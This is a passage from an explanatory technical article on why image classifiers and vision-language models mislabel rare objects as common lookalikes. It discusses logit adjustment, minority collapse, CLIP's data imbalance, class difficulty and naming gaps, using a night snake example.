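Changing the lengths of the arrows quadrupled accuracy on the rarest classes without new pictures or a change in the representation, so the network must already have been extracting useful information about many of these objects. Retraining the whole network with balanced sampling worked less well, reaching 46.3% accuracy overall. The skewed data had apparently produced a good representation and a badly adjusted last layer.

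But on ImageNet-LT, making the norms more equal closed only about half of the gap between common and rare classes. The network had been 58 points better on classes with many pictures than on classes with few, and it was still 28 points better after the change. Part of the narrowing came from a loss of 7 points on the common classes. The remaining gap may well be due to a shortage of pictures.

The results were better on iNaturalist 2018, a naturally uneven collection of pictures of 8,142 species. The largest network tested on it scored 78.2% on species with many pictures and 64.7% on those with few. This gap was much smaller to begin with, and making the norms more equal nearly closed it, changing the scores to 74.3% and 72.2%.

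*A Simple Long-Tailed Recognition Baseline via Vision-Language Model* (Ma, Geng and colleagues, 2021) provides good evidence that the rare classes of ImageNet-LT are not simply harder. On the same test, a CLIP model that had not trained on ImageNet-LT scored 59.4% on the classes with many pictures, 57.5% on the middle group and 57.6% on those with few. CLIP had learned from web pictures, which nobody had thinned out to match ImageNet-LT. Which classes are rare depends on each system's training data, and CLIP has rare classes of its own, such as the night snake.

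Common classes do not always have longer weight vectors. Menon and colleagues trained the same type of network with two standard optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, common classes had longer vectors, as Kang and colleagues had found. With Adam, length was either unrelated to class size or greater for rare classes. The two versions did about equally well on a balanced test, so a network can learn a preference for common labels without storing it in the lengths of its weight vectors. Equalising those lengths would not help the network trained with Adam.

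### Subtracting the prior from the logits

Menon and colleagues corrected the logits directly. Their method, logit adjustment, returns the label $y$ with the highest value of

$$f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the label's logit, $\pi_y$ is its share of the training data and $\tau$ is a number that sets the strength of the correction. With $\tau = 1$, it undoes the multiplication in Bayes' rule. A well-trained classifier's logits contain the logarithm of the likelihood plus the logarithm of the prior, and subtracting the second leaves the first.

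In the example, the logit for "night snake" minus the logit for "garter snake" is the natural logarithm of 0.05, or −3.0. The night snake's share of the training data is a thousandth of the garter snake's, so the correction adds log 1,000, or 6.9, to the difference. The result is +3.9, the logarithm of 50, and the system now labels the image "night snake". At half strength, with $\tau = 0.5$, the difference is about +0.5, so the label is still "night snake", but by a small margin.

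*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes how a user who has some idea of the local frequencies can replace the training prior with a better one. If there are ten garter snakes for every night snake where the pictures come from, the user subtracts log 10, or 2.3, from the 3.9, which leaves +1.6, or odds of 5 to 1 for the night snake. Often nobody knows the local frequencies. A survey, *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), describes a system, SADE, that trains separate classifiers for a skewed mix of classes, an even mix and a mix with the skew reversed, then combines them to suit the pictures it receives.

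The formula depends on good calibration, meaning that the classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. Many neural networks are poorly calibrated, which is why Menon and colleagues let $\tau$ differ from 1. If overconfidence doubles all of a network's logits, the difference in the example becomes −6.0. The standard correction raises that to only +0.9, and removing the prior completely requires $\tau = 2$.

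This view also assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use, and *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that scarce data can undermine this assumption. If all five training pictures of a snake show it coiled on sand, a classifier may learn that the species always looks that way. A photograph of one stretched out on a road will then fit the label badly. Correcting for label frequency can't fix this, because the shortage of pictures has distorted the classifier's estimate of the likelihood.

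Correcting too much only moves the errors to the common classes. Suppose a picture fits "garter snake" 500 times better than "night snake". Correcting once for the prior leaves the odds at 500 to 1 for the garter snake, as it should, but a second correction multiplies the night snake's odds by another 1,000, which puts them at 2 to 1 in its favour. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports a test with 100 classes in which researchers added balanced sampling to logit adjustment, which amounts to correcting roughly twice. Accuracy on the rare classes rose from 26.1% to 31.4%, but accuracy on the common classes fell from 62.4% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell by about 2 points.

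The basic correction was already old in 2020, and Menon and colleagues trace it to work on two-class problems in the 1990s. By 2022 it was in routine use. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes an entry that applied it to a collection with 6,472 pictures of the most common snake and five of the rarest, a ratio of nearly 1,300 to 1.

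*Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the prior a network has learned can differ from the class frequencies in its training data. It estimates the learned prior by averaging the probability the network gives each label over many pictures, and corrects for that instead of the class frequencies. This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points in twelve classifiers that already included some treatment for imbalance. For classifiers with fixed labels and known numbers of training pictures per label, a better estimate of the prior seems to offer little further gain. Vision-language models have no such counts, but researchers have adapted the correction to them as well.

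### Priors without a list of labels

A chatbot has no logit for "night snake" as a whole. It writes the name piece by piece, and the probability of the name is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

$$P(\text{name} \mid x, q) = \prod_t P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, x, q)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $q$ is the question and $w_t$ is the $t$-th piece of the name. Bayes' rule still applies, and the prior is now $P(\text{name} \mid q)$, the probability that the chatbot would give that answer to the question without any picture.

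Much of this prior comes from text. Builders usually start with a language model that has learned to predict the next word. The usual training loss is again cross-entropy, computed over the vocabulary instead of a list of species. Every training sentence that continues with "garter" where "night" was possible lowers the score of "night". An encyclopedia may have an article on each snake, but people mention garter snakes much more often in ordinary writing. A rare object can therefore be well documented and still have a low prior.

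*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such expectations influence what chatbots report about a picture. The researchers first tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1, on ordinary pictures of familiar things, such as animals, flags and the three-striped Adidas logo. All five named the subjects and counted their parts without error. The researchers then altered such pictures, for instance by adding a leg to a bird or a fourth stripe to the logo, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

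Average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17.05%, and it was only 1% for birds with three legs and 2.5% for mammals with five. About 76% of the answers matched the familiar but now wrong number, so roughly nine in ten errors were the error expected from a strong prior. When the researchers wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points, so a reminder of the familiar version made the familiar answer more likely.

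This shows that expectations can determine an answer, but it doesn't fully establish that the models had better evidence and overrode it. The perfect score on ordinary pictures may have come from memory, since a model can answer that a chicken has two legs without counting them. If a model can't count legs at all, the picture's likelihood ratio is near 1, and even a weak prior will decide the answer.

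Masking out the background helps to separate the two possibilities. It raised accuracy by about 21 points without adding any information about the number of legs or stripes. In the cases it corrected, at least, the models could extract the right number, and something else in the picture had led them to the familiar number.

Some of the bias did not come from outside knowledge. Vo and colleagues also made grids of dots or tally marks in which every cell but one followed a pattern, and the models often reported that the odd cell followed it too. The models could not have learned these grids from text, because the researchers had just invented them.

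Counting legs is also a different task from naming a species, and all five models date from early 2025. The closest parallel is that a three-legged chicken, like a night snake, resembles something much more common, and the system gives the answer that would be right for the common version.

In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and seven other models on generated pictures of implausible scenes, such as a black banana or a burning ice cube. They scored each picture by the question on which the model did worst. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 60% on the implausible pictures and 86% on ordinary ones, while people scored 96% on the implausible ones.

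The researchers then replaced every picture with random noise. The models still answered more than 95% of the ordinary set's common-sense questions correctly on average. A model can therefore score highly on a test of ordinary pictures by relying on its prior alone, so a chatbot's high score on common objects is weak evidence of how well it uses the picture.

Multiple-choice tests can introduce a preference unrelated to how common an object is. In the same study, GPT-4.1 chose the third option about twice as often as the fifth, after correction for the positions of the right answers. A model could therefore mislabel a rare snake as a common one because of where the names appear in the list, so a fair test has to shuffle the options.

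### Subtracting what a chatbot would have guessed

Noise can also be used to correct for the prior. If a chatbot is given a picture too distorted to identify, its scores for the possible names mostly reflect its prior. In the example, "night snake" scores 3.0 lower than "garter snake" on the clear picture and about 6.9 lower on the distorted one. Subtracting the second difference from the first puts "night snake" ahead by 3.9, the same result as logit adjustment, without requiring caption counts.

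Sicong Leng and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2023 under the name visual contrastive decoding. It scores each possible next piece of text by

$$(1 + \alpha)\, f_y(x) - \alpha\, f_y(x')$$

where $x'$ is the distorted picture and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, the difference in the example is 2 × (−3.0) + 6.9, or +0.9, and "night snake" wins. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the difference is −1.0 and it loses. If the distorted picture reveals the prior and nothing else, this formula leaves the prior in place and multiplies the evidence from the picture by $1 + \alpha$. It would therefore help most when the picture already favours the rare name clearly.

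Subtraction can promote absurd words, because a word with a very low score on the distorted picture gains a lot. The method therefore considers only words that already have a reasonable probability on the clear picture. This cut-off excludes some of the rare names that most need the correction. If it is set at a tenth of the leading word's probability, the night snake, at a twentieth, is excluded before the subtraction can help it.

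Leng and colleagues designed the method to stop chatbots from mentioning objects that aren't in a picture, and they tested it mainly on everyday objects. Its success there doesn't show that it would help a chatbot name rare species. A distorted picture may still show that the subject is a snake, in which case the subtraction removes some real evidence along with the prior.

### When rare classes merge

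All these corrections assume that the network can still tell the rare classes apart. Fang and colleagues found that it may not be able to when the imbalance is extreme. They studied a simplified mathematical model, which keeps the network's last layer and lets each training picture's representation take any value within a fixed size limit. In this model, they increased the imbalance ratio $R$, the number of pictures in each common class divided by the number in each rare class.

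As $R$ grew, the arrows for the rare classes turned towards one another. Above a certain ratio, they had the same length and direction. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. It happens because the common classes account for almost all of the penalty that training is designed to reduce. Spreading the common classes' arrows apart therefore reduces the penalty a lot, while keeping the rare arrows apart from one another barely reduces it.

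If "night snake" and "vine snake" have the same weight vector in the last layer, they get the same logit for every picture. Logit adjustment corrects for how common each label is by adding a constant to its logit. This can make one of the two labels always beat the other or leave them tied, but it can't make the choice between them depend on the picture.

Minority collapse is less of a problem in the example of the night snake and the garter snake. The merged arrow for the rare classes still differs from the garter snake's, so a correction could move the answer from "garter snake" to "one of the rare ones", without identifying which one. Minority collapse is an objection to the idea that adjusting the prior is enough, but the prior could still be the cause of errors in favour of common labels.

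Fang and colleagues proved that the arrows converge as $R$ tends to infinity. They found by numerical calculation that the arrows merge at a finite ratio, and experiments with real networks on FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 confirmed this. The required ratio depended on the network and on the number of common classes. For one network design with seven common classes and three rare ones, it was 5,000 on CIFAR10, which left a single training picture in each rare class. Training commonly includes a penalty on large weights, and a stronger penalty made the arrows merge at a lower ratio.

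Showing the network each rare picture many times during training moved the arrows apart again. On FashionMNIST with $R = 1{,}000$, this raised one network's accuracy on the rare classes from 20.3% to 57.2%, but another's only from 5.5% to 8.1%. Repeating the rare pictures 1,000 times, enough to balance the classes completely, never gave the best results. Presumably a network trained on the same six pictures thousands of times learns to recognize those pictures better than other pictures of the same kinds of object.

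Kang and colleagues' results suggest that ImageNet-LT, where the largest class has 256 times as many pictures as the smallest, is not in this extreme state. The networks represented the rare classes distinctly enough that choosing the class with the nearest average representation, out of a thousand classes, correctly labeled 28% of the rare-class test pictures.

Parashar and colleagues found that chatbots confuse rare objects with common ones that look like them, so the preference for common labels seems to decide among similar-looking candidates. The errors of web-trained models don't look like complete collapse either, in which all rare classes merge. A system in that state would be as likely to confuse a night snake with an ocarina as with another rare snake.

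## The view that resemblance and unusual views matter more than rarity

On this view, a system calls a night snake a garter snake because the two look alike or because a leaf hides half the snake. It would make the same mistake even if night snakes were common, and rarity alone would not cause such errors.

Resemblance to other objects may explain why a model recognises some objects far more often than others with equally few captions. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* reports that the captions of YFCC-15M mention the potter's wheel, the Sussex spaniel and the curly-coated retriever once each. A CLIP model trained on that collection recognised 72% of the potter's wheels, 22% of the spaniels and 6% of the retrievers. Few things look like a potter's wheel, whereas ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog.

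The comparison is imperfect, since someone photographing a potter's wheel may just write "pottery". The model also did better on the Kuvasz, a white dog with several lookalikes and no captions, than on the spaniel or the retriever. Still, 29 ImageNet classes had fewer than ten captions each, and the model recognised at least half the test pictures in 12 of them, including all the pictures in one class with three captions.

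### Large gaps between equally common classes

If rarity were necessary for these errors, a network trained on equal numbers of pictures of everything should recognise everything about equally well. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Classes Are Not Equal*, found that it doesn't. These are their results for one network design, ResNet-50, trained from scratch on each collection:

| Collection | Pictures per class | Best class | Worst class |
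|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | about 1,200 for training | 100% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 500 for training | 98% | 51% |
| Food101 | 750 for training | 98.4% | 55.2% |
| Stanford Cars | about 42 for training | 95.3% | 31.0% |
| FGVC Aircraft | about 33 for training | 91.2% | 9.0% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | about 200 in all | 79.0% | 16.0% |
| Flowers102 | 40 to 258 in all | 100% | 4.7% |

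The best class in ImageNet was "ostrich" and the worst was "screen". Cui and colleagues describe eight datasets as balanced. This overstates the balance of Flowers102 and of the web pictures used to train CLIP, whose builders only reduced the imbalance, but the other six datasets are enough to support the argument.

Comparing only the best and worst of 1,000 classes exaggerates the spread in accuracy, because each class has just 50 test pictures and luck affects the extremes. Averages over larger groups are more reliable. Cui and colleagues sorted the ImageNet classes into easy, medium and hard thirds by ResNet-50's accuracy, which was 93.1% on the easy third and 59.4% on the hard third. ViT-B, a network with a quite different design, scored 95.4% and 68.9% on the same two groups, so the difficulty isn't specific to one network.

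Some of the errors come from the test labels. Keyboards and monitors often appear in the same photograph, but ImageNet's original labels name only one object per picture. When Cui and colleagues used revised labels that accept several answers, accuracy on the worst class rose from 16% to 45%. That still leaves a gap of 55 points, which neither rarity nor the one-label rule explains.

### Why adjusting the last layer does not close these gaps

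Kang and colleagues found that skewed data left a network with a good representation but a badly adjusted last layer. Cui and colleagues looked for the same fault in networks trained on balanced data and didn't find it. The weight vectors for easy and hard labels were about equally long. Most hard labels also had vectors that pointed further away from the other labels than the easy labels' vectors did, which should have made the hard classes easier to tell apart.

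Cui and colleagues then removed the influence of the learned last layer in two ways. In one test, they gave each picture the most common label among the 20 training pictures with the most similar representations. In the other, they trained networks with a fixed last layer that gave no label a built-in advantage, because every label's weight vector had the same length and every pair of vectors met at the same angle. The large gaps between classes remained in both tests, so the representation itself must fail to separate the hard classes.

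They also treated difficulty as if it were rarity. They applied corrections designed for long-tailed data, including that of Menon and colleagues, but replaced each class's frequency with the network's average confidence in the right label. This raised accuracy on the hard third by 2.0 points but lowered it by 1.3 on the medium third and 1.4 on the easy third. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 77.8% to 77.6%. On ImageNet-LT, by contrast, adjusting the last layer had raised overall accuracy.

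### Labels that networks overuse without a frequency advantage

A label can collect many wrong answers without being common. Cui and colleagues show this with an equation that holds for each label once training has settled:

$$G_p + G_n = N$$

$N$ is the number of training pictures with that label. $G_p$ is the total probability that the network gives the label on those pictures, and $G_n$ is the total it gives the label on all other pictures. The night snake's probability of 1/21 came from the same kind of balance. If there are 1,000 training pictures of screens, and the network gives "screen" a total probability of 300 on pictures of monitors and desks, its total on the pictures of screens must be 700, an average of 70%.

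On ImageNet-LT, the network predicted common classes too often, for pictures of both common and rare classes. On the balanced ImageNet, it predicted hard classes too often, mostly for pictures of other hard classes.

Cui and colleagues conclude that this overuse causes the low accuracy. The equation can't establish that, because it would also hold if the low accuracy caused the overuse. If a network is unsure about real screens, $G_p$ is low and $G_n$ has to be high. In either case, finding that many snakes are wrongly labeled "garter snake" doesn't prove that the label's frequency is responsible.

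The hard classes also look more varied. ImageNet's "velvet" class includes bags and clothes for people and pets, while ostriches, macaws and trilobites usually appear in simple scenes. Cui and colleagues found that the representations of hard classes were more spread out, which made them more likely to overlap with those of other classes.

### CLIP is less sensitive to imbalance than a fixed-list classifier

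*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* tests whether rarity is enough to cause the errors by comparing CLIP with ordinary classifiers on the same kinds of skewed data. It correlates each class's number of training pictures with the model's accuracy on that class, and with how often the model returns the class's name. It uses the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

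| Training collection | Accuracy, classifier | Accuracy, CLIP | Times returned, classifier | Times returned, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| LAIONet | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| YFCC-15M | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

The last two columns are more informative. The test set was balanced, so a system with no bias toward common labels should return common and rare names about equally often. The classifiers returned common names far more often than rare ones, while CLIP returned them only slightly more often on two of the three collections.

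ImageNet-Captions gives the fairest comparison because both types of model could learn from the same roughly 450,000 pictures. In YFCC-15M, a fixed-list classifier can use only the roughly 2.9 million pictures whose captions matched an ImageNet label.

### Most batches leave the rare name out

The proposed explanation is that CLIP rarely compares a picture with all the names it could have. It trains on batches, here of 1,024 pictures and their captions, and compares each picture only with the captions in the same batch. A batch from ImageNet-Captions contains about 600 of the 1,000 classes. A batch from a web dataset contains a far smaller share of the kinds of things in the full dataset.

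When CLIP trains on a picture of a garter snake, it can lower its score for "night snake" only if the batch happens to include a night snake caption, whereas a classifier with a fixed list of labels lowers that score every time.

The snake example from the previous section shows how much this could matter. Suppose the million garter snake pictures and thousand night snake pictures are part of a collection of 400 million, and CLIP trains on batches of 1,000. An average batch then contains 2.5 garter snake captions and 0.0025 night snake captions. In one pass through the collection, CLIP compares the 500 ambiguous night snake pictures with a total of about 1,250 garter snake captions as wrong answers (500 × 2.5). It compares the 10,000 ambiguous garter snake pictures with a total of only about 25 night snake captions (10,000 × 0.0025).

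So when both names are available for an ambiguous picture, "night snake" is right 50 times as often as "garter snake". This equals the likelihood ratio. The prior cancels out because "garter snake" is more often the right answer but also more often present as a wrong one. Real CLIP models won't match this ideal, because they have to estimate the ratio from few examples and captions share words such as "snake".

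The researchers tested the explanation by training an ordinary classifier in a similar way. At each step, they had it choose from only a random subset of the 1,000 labels, with common labels more likely to be included. The researchers tried subsets of 50, 100, 200 and 500 labels, as well as the full list. Smaller subsets weakened the link between a class's frequency and how often the classifier predicted it, until the classifier was about as unbiased as a CLIP model trained on simple captions of the form "a photo of a ...". Medium-sized subsets also raised accuracy, and about 100 labels worked best.

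In a more extreme version, the researchers removed every training picture of 50 classes. The classifier's weight vectors for those classes merged, much as in the minority collapse that Fang and colleagues described. Replacing the last layer with vectors from CLIP's text encoder, which processes captions, barely helped on its own. Once the researchers also used only some of the labels at each step, the classifier began to recognise classes it had never been shown.

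The same technique helped DINO, a method that learns from pictures without captions or labels by sorting them into 65,536 groups it creates. Training DINO on the skewed LAIONet instead of ImageNet lowered its average score over 12 tests from 60.8% to 56.7%. Using only a random quarter of the groups at each training step raised the score to 60.0%.

### More robust does not mean unaffected

These results are consistent with the finding by Udandarao and colleagues that accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the count. A correlation of 0.41 is well above zero, and squaring it shows that frequency accounts for about 17% of the variation in the accuracy ranking. For the classifier trained on YFCC-15M, the share is about 41%. Udandarao and colleagues plotted averages, which hide most of the remaining variation. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* averaged its own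 results in the same way, and the rare classes also scored lower, with a wide spread around each average.

CLIP's advantage also depends on how much data it was trained on. When researchers cut rare classes in ImageNet-Captions to one picture each, a CLIP model trained from scratch failed on them too. A model that started with the text encoder from a CLIP model trained on a far larger collection did much better.

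As training data grows, resemblance seems to account for more of the errors. Models trained on 12 or 15 million pictures had trouble distinguishing low-accuracy classes from most other classes. Models trained on 400 million or more separated such classes well from nearly all others and confused them only with their nearest neighbours. Some of those neighbours could not be separated with any number of pictures, such as ImageNet's separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

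Frequency still affected how well these large models recognized birds and flowers, which have many lookalikes. This agrees with the 29-point gap between common and rare birds that Parashar and colleagues reported. Rarity may make an object much harder to recognize when it differs from a common relative only in the markings on its head, but only slightly harder when it looks like nothing else.

### Common objects in unfamiliar places

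Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, provide many pictures of the same species against the same few backgrounds. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used pictures from twenty traps to test whether systems trained at some locations worked at others. The systems did poorly at the new locations, and their accuracy fell more in naming the animal than in finding it in the picture. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, wrote that accuracy in a new region sometimes fell "catastrophically". They blamed both the new backgrounds and species missing from the training pictures, so only part of the fall is evidence for this view.

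Household goods pose a similar problem. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday things in homes around the world, with each household's income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six recognition systems on it. Their accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those above $3,500, and about 15 points higher for pictures from the United States than for pictures from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Soap and beds are common objects, but the versions in poor homes may well be rare in training data.

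These systems are old, and their scores don't show how well current ones perform, but the problem persists. *WildIng* (2026) introduced a model meant to cope with changes of region and tested it on animals from the African savanna and the deserts of the American southwest. The pictures from the southwest include animals blurred by movement, cut off by the edge of the frame, or standing so close to the camera that their proportions look wrong.

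Later work on Dollar Street has tried to separate the possible causes. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 of the photographs with three typical pictures of the same class. They noted differences in pose, size, style and type, and whether something blocked the view. With these notes, researchers can tell whether a picture of a bed is unusual because of how the bed was photographed or because of the bed itself.

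Sometimes a system names an object correctly but is marked wrong because the label is unusual. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat that Dollar Street labels "bed" because someone sleeps on it. The researchers added each object's standard name and a description of its purpose, so that graders can assess name and purpose separately.

An unusual view may help explain why the wrong answer is a common object when combined with the label prior, but not by itself. A picture of a polar bear on grass is weaker evidence for "polar bear" than a picture of one on ice, so a modest prior preference for a more common animal can decide the answer.

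### Confusions between the same two classes

If resemblance causes the errors, models should repeatedly confuse the same pairs of classes, as *The Value of Being Wrong* found. In *CAPT*, Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a model based on CLIP that labelled terriers in the Oxford pet photographs as bulldogs 30 times and rarely mistook them for anything else.

CAPT trains on the model's mistakes. It records which pictures the model put in which wrong class, has a language model describe what the confused classes share and how they differ, and uses both to adjust CLIP with 16 labelled pictures per class. This reportedly resolved 50.72% of the confusable pairs of pictures, but accuracy over 11 datasets was only slightly higher than that of PromptKD, a method from 2024. CAPT averaged 87.41% on the classes it trained on and 80.90% on new ones, compared with 86.96% and 80.73% for PromptKD.

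Repeated confusions also fit the label-prior view, since a model that prefers common labels would mislabel a terrier as the same lookalike every time. The success of CAPT is consistent with both explanations. Sixteen labelled pictures of each class teach the model how terriers differ from bulldogs, but they also give it more pictures of the rarer breed and a balanced set to learn from.

### Rarity may itself make views unusual

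Defenders of the too-few-pictures explanation can reply that a view is unusual only relative to a system's training pictures, and that those pictures include fewer views of a rare object. Suppose one photograph in 100 of any snake shows it from below. A species with 4,000 training pictures will have about 40 taken from below, while a species with 40 pictures has only a 33% chance of having at least one.

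Cui and colleagues' own results lend this reply some support. They suggest that classes with equal numbers of pictures can still be unbalanced in variety, because the same number of pictures covers a varied class more thinly. If 1,200 pictures of ostriches show three kinds of scene and 1,200 pictures of velvet show 60, there are on average 400 pictures of each kind of ostrich scene but only 20 of each kind of velvet scene, so each velvet scene is in effect rare.

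If resemblance and unusual views matter more than rarity, extra variety should help the hard classes most. Cui and colleagues added variety by distorting training pictures and blending them with one another. Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points on the hard third of ImageNet and by 1.4 points on the easy third. But the easy classes had little room to improve, and their errors fell by about 23%, compared with about 13% for the hard classes. The larger accuracy gain on the hard classes is therefore weaker support for this view than it first appears.

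A test with real pictures is consistent with the reply. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* compared several versions of LAIONet, each with about 450,000 pictures. Some versions included only pictures whose captions closely matched a class's definition, which left pictures that looked much alike, and others relaxed this rule. The more varied the pictures within each class, the less a CLIP model's accuracy depended on how common the class was.

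However, a large number of pictures doesn't guarantee variety. A camera trap can take thousands of pictures of one species in front of the same bush, and these may do little to help a model recognize the species in another valley. For the night snake, researchers could train one model on 50 photographs from 50 places and another on 50 from a single terrarium. If the first model did nearly as well as one trained on 5,000 photographs, the main problem would be a lack of varied views, and a few well-chosen photographs could fix it.

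## The view that the system knows the object but cannot name it from a picture

A chatbot may write an accurate paragraph about the night snake, including the dark bar behind its eye, and still label a photograph of one "garter snake". On this view, the system has stored plenty of information about the object, but the picture doesn't lead it to that information, so it gives the name of another object that the picture does lead it to.

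### What an encyclopedia article leaves out

A language model trained on enough articles about snakes rates "nocturnal", "blotched" and "Mexico" as more probable after the words "night snake". This training involves no pictures, so a chatbot needs three more steps to identify the snake in a photograph. First, its image encoder, which converts the picture into lists of numbers, has to preserve information about the dark bar behind the snake's eye. The language model then has to treat those numbers as equivalent to the words "a dark bar behind the eye". Finally, it has to produce the name from that description, although the articles it was trained on give the name first.

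Matching a photograph to a written description is hard. Most of an article on a snake covers its range, diet and breeding, which no photograph shows. Much of the rest also fits other snakes, since many are small, slim and blotched. A long article may contain only one or two phrases that separate the species from its lookalikes.

The image encoder can also fail. LLaVA 1.5, an open-source chatbot from 2023, uses CLIP's image encoder unchanged, so its language model receives only what CLIP learned to extract. If CLIP could match its training pictures to their captions without using the bar behind the snake's eye, the encoder's output may not include the bar, and training the language model on more text about snakes would not restore it. In an informal test by Parashar and colleagues on a sample of rare birds, flowers, fungi, snakes and household items, LLaVA 1.5 recognised none and GPT-4V recognised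 some.

### Captions without the name

CLIP learns names from captions, but many captions leave out the specific name. Someone who photographs a night snake may write "snake on our porch" or "look who came to dinner". CLIP learns to match the picture to "snake" from the first caption and learns no name for the animal from the second.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 pictures of night snakes. Of their captions, 500 give the species, 8,000 give only "snake" and 1,500 mention no animal. A system trained on the collection can learn what the animal looks like from all 10,000 pictures, but can learn its name from only 500. A chatbot trained to write such captions would also learn to write "snake" 16 times as often as "night snake". Here it might be enough to correct the other 9,500 captions, whereas the too-few-pictures view implies collecting more photographs.

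Some collections leave names out deliberately. According to Udandarao and colleagues, CC-3M contains no proper nouns because its builders intended it for training captioning models. A model therefore cannot learn the name of a particular landmark from its captions, however many pictures of that landmark the collection includes.

Udandarao and colleagues also measured how often pictures and captions fail to match. They counted a pair as mismatched if their search of the caption and the tagging program RAM++, which labels the picture, found no concept in common. Mismatched pairs made up 5.31% of LAION-400M (about 22 million pairs), 16.81% of CC-3M and 17.25% of CC-12M. The share was highest, at 36.48%, in YFCC-15M, whose captions come from users of the photo-sharing site Flickr.

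These figures don't measure how often captions fail to name the main object, because a single shared concept is enough for a match. If a night snake is lying on a rock and the caption says "snake on a rock", the pair can match on "rock". But the figures could also overstate mismatches, since a correctly captioned picture counts as mismatched if RAM++ misses the object.

The low figure for LAION-400M also has a problem, because filtering may have reduced it. The dataset's builders used a CLIP model to discard pairs whose text seemed to fit the picture badly. If that model didn't recognise night snakes, it may have given correct captions low scores, and the filter would then have removed some of the few pictures captioned with that name.

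### The same object under a more common name

A system may also have learned an object under a different name from the one in the test. To address this, Parashar and colleagues' REAL-Prompt method replaces each class name with its most frequent synonym in the training captions. For example, "cash machine" becomes "ATM", which is ten times as frequent in LAION.

The synonyms were the ones ChatGPT had suggested for the caption counts. Some were too loose, such as "big cat" for the tiger, which could be confused with ImageNet's "tabby cat". The researchers therefore used CLIP's text encoder to discard any synonym that was closer to another class's name than to the original one. The model and the test pictures stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the names. These are the results for a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M:

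| Test set | Original names | Most frequent synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.9% | 63.6% |
| Flowers | 68.0% | 76.6% |
| Cars | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Aircraft | 16.7% | 18.0% |
| Pets | 86.7% | 88.8% |
| Food | 80.9% | 81.0% |
| Textures | 54.5% | 59.9% |
| Satellite pictures | 51.5% | 57.5% |
| Average | 62.6% | 66.0% |

The gain of almost 9 points on flowers is good evidence for this view, because the model could evidently recognise many of these flowers but had learned them under other names. Image generators have the same problem when they turn a name into a picture. When Parashar and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for a "thorn apple", a poisonous plant with trumpet-shaped flowers, it drew an apple with thorns. It drew the plant correctly when they called it "datura".

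Adding descriptions to the names was less useful. Two earlier methods, DCLIP and CuPL, have a language model describe what each class looks like, as in "a tiger, which has sharp claws", and give CLIP the description along with the name. They scored 62.1% and 63.7% on ImageNet, compared with 62.9% without descriptions. CuPL lowered accuracy on flowers from 68.0% to 65.8% but raised it on textures from 54.5% to 59.1%, perhaps because a texture is easier to describe than the difference between two flowers. So even when CLIP is given a written description of an object, it often can't use it to pick out the right picture.

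Over nine test sets (the eight above and one of birds), REAL-Prompt raised average accuracy on the rarest fifth of classes from 52.5% to 56.9%. Nearly half of that gain came from the satellite pictures, where accuracy on the rare classes rose from 23.9% to 41.9%. The average gain over the other eight sets was about 2.6 points. Accuracy rose by 1.0 point on rare ImageNet classes and 0.5 on rare birds, but fell by 1.1 points on rare aircraft types. Better names therefore did very little for the birds and aircraft, which, like the night snake, have close lookalikes. The method also can't help an object that has no more common name.

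### Typing the name instead of showing the picture

A more direct way to test this view is to ask a chatbot the same question twice, once with a picture of the object and once with its name. Two studies from 2024 made this kind of comparison. Using their Finer benchmark, Jeonghwan Kim and Heng Ji found that chatbots such as LLaVA 1.5 and GPT-4V could describe a picture in general terms but did badly at naming fine categories, such as dog breeds. The models also responded differently to a concept in text than in a picture. Ido Cohen and colleagues built PopVQA, which tests separately whether a model can name the subject of a picture and whether it can answer questions about that subject. Models answered factual questions less accurately when given a picture of the subject than when given its name.

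*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to newer models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers tested four fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B, on 1,257 questions from a test called ViQuAE. The questions are about people, places and works of art shown in a picture but not named in the question. A model has to recognise the subject, which the researchers call the entity, and then recall a fact about it.

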